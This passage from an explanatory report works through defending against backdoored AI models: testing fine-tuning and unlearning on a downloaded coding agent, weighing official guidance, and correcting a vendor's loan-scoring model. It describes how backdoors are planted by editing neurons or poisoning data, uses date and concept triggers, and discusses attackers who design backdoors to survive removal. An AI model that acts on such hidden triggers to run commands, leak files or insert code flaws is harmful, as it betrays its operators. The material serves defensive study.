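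However, the researchers changed OrthoPurify's settings for this test. The method deletes directions that differ from those of clean training by more than a chosen angle, which they lowered from 50 to 20 degrees. A real defender would have to choose the lower angle without seeing the attack. The researchers recommend the lowest angle that preserves performance on clean data, which the defender can measure, but a different attack might still evade the method at that angle.

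## A worked argument for one downloaded model

Suppose a software company downloads a coding model with 8 billion parameters from a public repository. The publisher describes it as a fine-tuned version of a well-known open-weight model. The company wants to fine-tune it again on its own code and run it as an agent that reads repositories, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes. The company and its test results below are imaginary.

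The company is in the same position as the defender in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. It has the weights but does not know the trigger, the target behaviour or how an attacker might have planted a backdoor. It can train the model further only on data it makes or collects itself.

### What official and industry guidance says

AI 100-2 is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, published by NIST, the US standards agency. The March 2025 edition (NIST, 2025) describes pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as steps to take once someone has detected a backdoor, but the company has not detected one.

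NIST also warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that backdoors can survive both a user's fine-tuning and safety training. It calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. It advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that harmful outputs do less damage.

Microsoft gave similar advice on 10 November 2026, when it published an attack called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent run an attacker's command. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the attack reuses dormant neurons and needs no retraining. The attack's trigger could be a date. Microsoft had not seen real attackers use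 it.

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises organisations that run agents to:

- compare every saved version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update
- add tests for hidden triggers, and use advanced AI agents to audit the weights
- give the agent only the permissions it needs
- run the code it writes in an isolated sandbox
- restrict outbound network traffic
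- require a person to approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

This advice covers agents in general. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes Microsoft's warning that internally developed models need the same attention to the integrity of their weights. Two days after the Lazarus post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that, for coding agents specifically, poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The company therefore also has to check its own fine-tuning data.

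### What the company does

The company follows five steps.

1. Scan the downloaded files for malware. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem from backdoors, because malware in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model.
2. Compare the weights with those of the declared base model.
3. Fine-tune the model on the company's own code.
4. Plant a test backdoor and unlearn it.
5. Freeze the result and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

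In the second step, the company looks for large changes to a small number of weight vectors. Pogorelec reports that such changes are typical of implanted neurons, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. The comparison would miss a backdoor already in the base model and might miss one that the publisher planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

If the comparison looks suspicious, the company should discard the model. AI News, a trade publication, gives the same advice for models flagged by a Microsoft backdoor scanner, which can detect backdoors but not repair them. Removal is for a model that has passed these checks but may still have a backdoor.

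To test how well steps 3 and 4 work, the company plants 93 known backdoors, each in its own copy of the downloaded model, and puts every copy through both steps. It draws the backdoors at random from a written list, with 31 in each of three trigger classes: fixed strings, context (such as dates or text returned by a tool) and concepts. It plants some by fine-tuning and others by editing weights. The target behaviours are running an unwanted command, leaking a file and adding a particular flaw to code.

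The company can adapt published tests for the list. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a year-triggered code backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The defence also has to work in JavaScript, which is missing from the defender's training data. The company includes a similar test because its repositories contain several languages.

A backdoor counts as a survivor if it still works on any of 300 triggered tasks after treatment, or if slight retraining restores it faster than the same retraining installs it in a control copy. The company decides in advance to accept one survivor. Each copy takes six hours, so the whole test takes about 23 days. One backdoor survives, and its trigger is a concept.

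### The claim and its five parts

The company's top claim is that any backdoor of the tested kinds in this model no longer works and that the model is still useful as a coding agent.

#### Coverage

With one survivor among 93 random draws, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the backdoors on its list would survive. For concept triggers alone, one survivor among 31 gives an upper bound of about 14%.

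A real attacker may use a backdoor that is not on the list. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by a security vendor, describes backdoors in five open-weight models, each planted with one small fine-tune. A concept trigger has no fixed string to search for, because the model infers it from many small cues. These triggers are harder to train, and the model sometimes learns the wrong cue.

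The company can test more concepts but cannot list them all, so its evidence does not answer this objection. NIST cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. The company therefore has to state its assumptions in the claim.

#### Effect

If a backdoor fails on all 300 triggered tasks, its true ASR is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. That may still be too high for an agent. If the trigger is in a file that the agent reads for every task, an ASR of 1% gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tasks.

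More testing would lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Restricting what the agent can do helps more, at least against some target behaviours. An agent that cannot reach outside servers cannot send them a stolen file. But a sandbox does not stop it from adding a subtle flaw to the company's product, because writing code is its job. The company has to rely on human reviewers to catch the flaw, and they may miss it.

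The company would also need to test the removal method and these limits together. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested one model in one agent framework and left combinations with system-level defences to future work.

#### Use

The company measures clean performance on 400 of its own programming tasks. The fine-tuned model solves 61% before unlearning and 59% afterwards. Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the real loss could be zero or several points.

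The company should compare the treated model with the same model before treatment, since even an untreated model fails many tasks. The unmodified Qwen3-8B solved only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, depending on the type of work. The researchers also trained a version on clean examples alone to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of planting a backdoor, and the company can do the same.

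As with rare image classes, the average could hide a serious loss on important work such as security fixes. The company can answer this objection fairly well by testing those tasks separately.

#### Durability

The retraining tests show that the treatment did more than suppress the planted backdoors, except the one that survived. These results apply only to the version the company tested. If the company fine-tunes the model every three months, each round could reactivate an old backdoor or add a new one through poisoned data. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware could also activate a dormant behaviour.

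No test of the current version can rule this out. The company can instead limit the claim to one hash and repeat the procedure whenever the weights change. Comparing versions after every update, as Microsoft advises, would help it notice unauthorised changes.

#### Harmlessness

Step 4 adds a backdoor on purpose, so the company checks that the test trigger no longer works. The company cannot check whether the attacker's unknown trigger now sets off the test action, which happened in some of the agent experiments described earlier.

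The company can reduce the damage by choosing a test action that resembles a real attack but does no harm, such as sending a dummy file to a server it controls. This is safer than planting a backdoor that commits a real theft, and probably closer to an attacker's goal than making the model write an insult. The 93 copies show how well this version of the method works on known backdoors, but that only partly answers the objection for the unknown one.

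### Why survival rates cannot simply be multiplied

The company could have tried to save time by testing the two steps separately. Suppose fine-tuning lets through 20% of backdoors and unlearning lets through 10%. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that only 2% survive both. The correct formula is

Pr[survives both] = Pr[survives fine-tuning] × Pr[survives unlearning, given that it survived fine-tuning].

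The second factor is 10% only if surviving one step is independent of surviving the other. If every backdoor that survives unlearning also survives fine-tuning, the second factor is 50% and the total is 10%. If no backdoor survives both, the total is zero. So the two separate rates are consistent with any total from 0% to 10%.

If some backdoors are harder to remove than others, as in this invented population, that is enough to produce a high total.

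| Kind of backdoor | Share of all backdoors | Survive fine-tuning | Survive unlearning | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | 80% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hard to remove | 20% | 80% | 42% | 33.6% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 6.8% |

Within each kind of backdoor, fine-tuning and unlearning are independent. But over the whole population, 6.8% of backdoors survive both, more than three times the figure you get by multiplying the two overall survival rates. This is because fine-tuning removes most of the easy backdoors, so those left for unlearning are mainly hard ones.

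One reason to expect this in the company's case is that fine-tuning and unlearning both change weights through gradients, and both may leave a backdoor in dormant neurons almost untouched. NIST reports that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, backdoors similarly last longer in the parameters that the model uses least.

Multiplying failure rates can also count the same step twice. In the agent experiments described earlier, planting failed to fully erase 44% of the original backdoors, and one in 22 (4.5%) still worked after unlearning. Multiplying these figures gives 2%, but the 4.5% already includes the effect of planting.

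The company avoids these problems by putting each of its 93 copies through the whole sequence and counting what is left at the end, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the steps interact.

The same caution applies to the sandbox and the human reviewers. An attacker who expects a sandbox can choose a target behaviour that works inside it, such as writing flawed code. So the company cannot estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the survival rate of backdoors by the failure rate of a sandbox that it tested against ordinary malware.

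### Two versions of the final claim

A manager who wants a short statement might write:

> We have removed any backdoors from the model. Fine-tuning stops 80% of backdoors and unlearning stops 90%, so at most 2% could remain. The agent is safe to use.

The evidence does not support this statement. "Any backdoors" includes kinds the company never tested, and the 2% figure depends on an assumption of independence. The statement leaves out what the attacker knew and would seem to apply to every later version of the model. "Safe" also covers problems unrelated to backdoors, such as ordinary programming mistakes.

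The following version is narrower, but the evidence supports it.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 1.3, identified by its hash, after fine-tuning and unlearning |
| Trigger classes | The fixed strings, contexts and concepts on our written list |
| Target behaviours | Running an unwanted command, leaking a file or adding one of the listed coding flaws |
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker did not know our procedure or design the backdoor to survive it |
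| Result | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of backdoors drawn at random from our list would survive, and at most 14% of those with concept triggers |
| Meaning of "survive" | The backdoor works on at least one of 300 triggered tasks, or returns unusually fast after slight retraining |
| Clean performance | 59% of our 400 test tasks, compared with 61% before unlearning |
| Conditions of use | The agent runs in a sandbox without general internet access, and a person reviews every change to the code |
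| The claim is void if | Anyone changes the weights, compresses the model or gives the agent new tools or permissions; we find a trigger that works; or we learn that the attacker prepared for our procedure |

The 5% alone does not give the chance that this model has a working backdoor. That chance also depends on how many downloaded models have backdoors, which nobody knows, and on how closely real backdoors resemble those on the list.

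The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Research on planting and unlearning is public, so an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid this method, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. An outside team could try to do this for the company, but the team's failure would not rule out a better attack.

The narrower claim could support letting the agent propose changes for people to review, but not letting it run unattended with passwords for the company's live systems.

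### A risk score where a proof could apply

A second invented company, a lender, buys a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000 using 20 numerical features. The vendor might have hidden a backdoor that gives certain applicants a good score. The lender uses the correction method for near-linear functions described earlier, which queries the model at random points.

The lender's argument has four premises:

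1. The correct score is within 0.025 points of a linear function of the 20 features.
2. Inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region.
3. On at least 99% of those inputs, the model's score is within 0.025 points of the correct one.
4. The model is fixed, so its answer to one query does not depend on earlier queries.

If the premises are true, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues implies that, for every applicant, the corrected score is within 10 points of the linear function, with at most a 0.02% chance of failure. The figure 0.025 is the permitted error of 10 points divided by 20 times the number of features.

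The lender needs evidence for the argument's premises, not a list of triggers or a set of planted backdoors. The vendor may know the whole procedure except the random numbers.

| | Coding agent | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the argument | Inference from 93 known backdoors to an unknown one | Deduction from a theorem |
| Backdoors covered | Those on the list | All, if the premises hold |
| Attacker who knows the procedure | Not covered | Covered |
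| What remains | Up to 5% of listed backdoors may survive | Errors of up to 10 points, and a 0.02% chance of failure |
| How the argument could fail | The unknown backdoor differs from the tested ones | A premise is false |
| After the model changes | Repeat the full test | Check the model's accuracy again |

The lender can easily meet the fourth premise by running its own copy of the model instead of querying the vendor's server. It can also easily check the third by comparing the model's scores with the correct ones on 299 random inputs. If every score is within 0.025 points of the correct one, the lender can be 95% confident that the same is true for at least 99% of inputs.

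The precision requirement is harder to meet. If the vendor rounds scores to whole points, rounding alone can cause an error of 0.5, which is 20 times the limit. The guaranteed margin would then grow from 10 points to 200, making the corrected score useless for most decisions. The lender therefore needs the unrounded output. Even then, a person should review applicants within 10 points of the cutoff, because the vendor could still influence those decisions.

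The most serious objection is that real applicants are not uniformly distributed. People with high incomes, for example, tend to ask for larger loans. The lender could query uniformly distributed imaginary applicants instead, but it would then have to know that the model is accurate for them too. If it can calculate correct scores for 299 imaginary applicants, it can also fit its own linear model, which needs as few as 21 suitable examples when the scores are exact. Correction would be worthwhile only if the lender had good evidence from elsewhere that the model was accurate but could not easily obtain correct scores itself.
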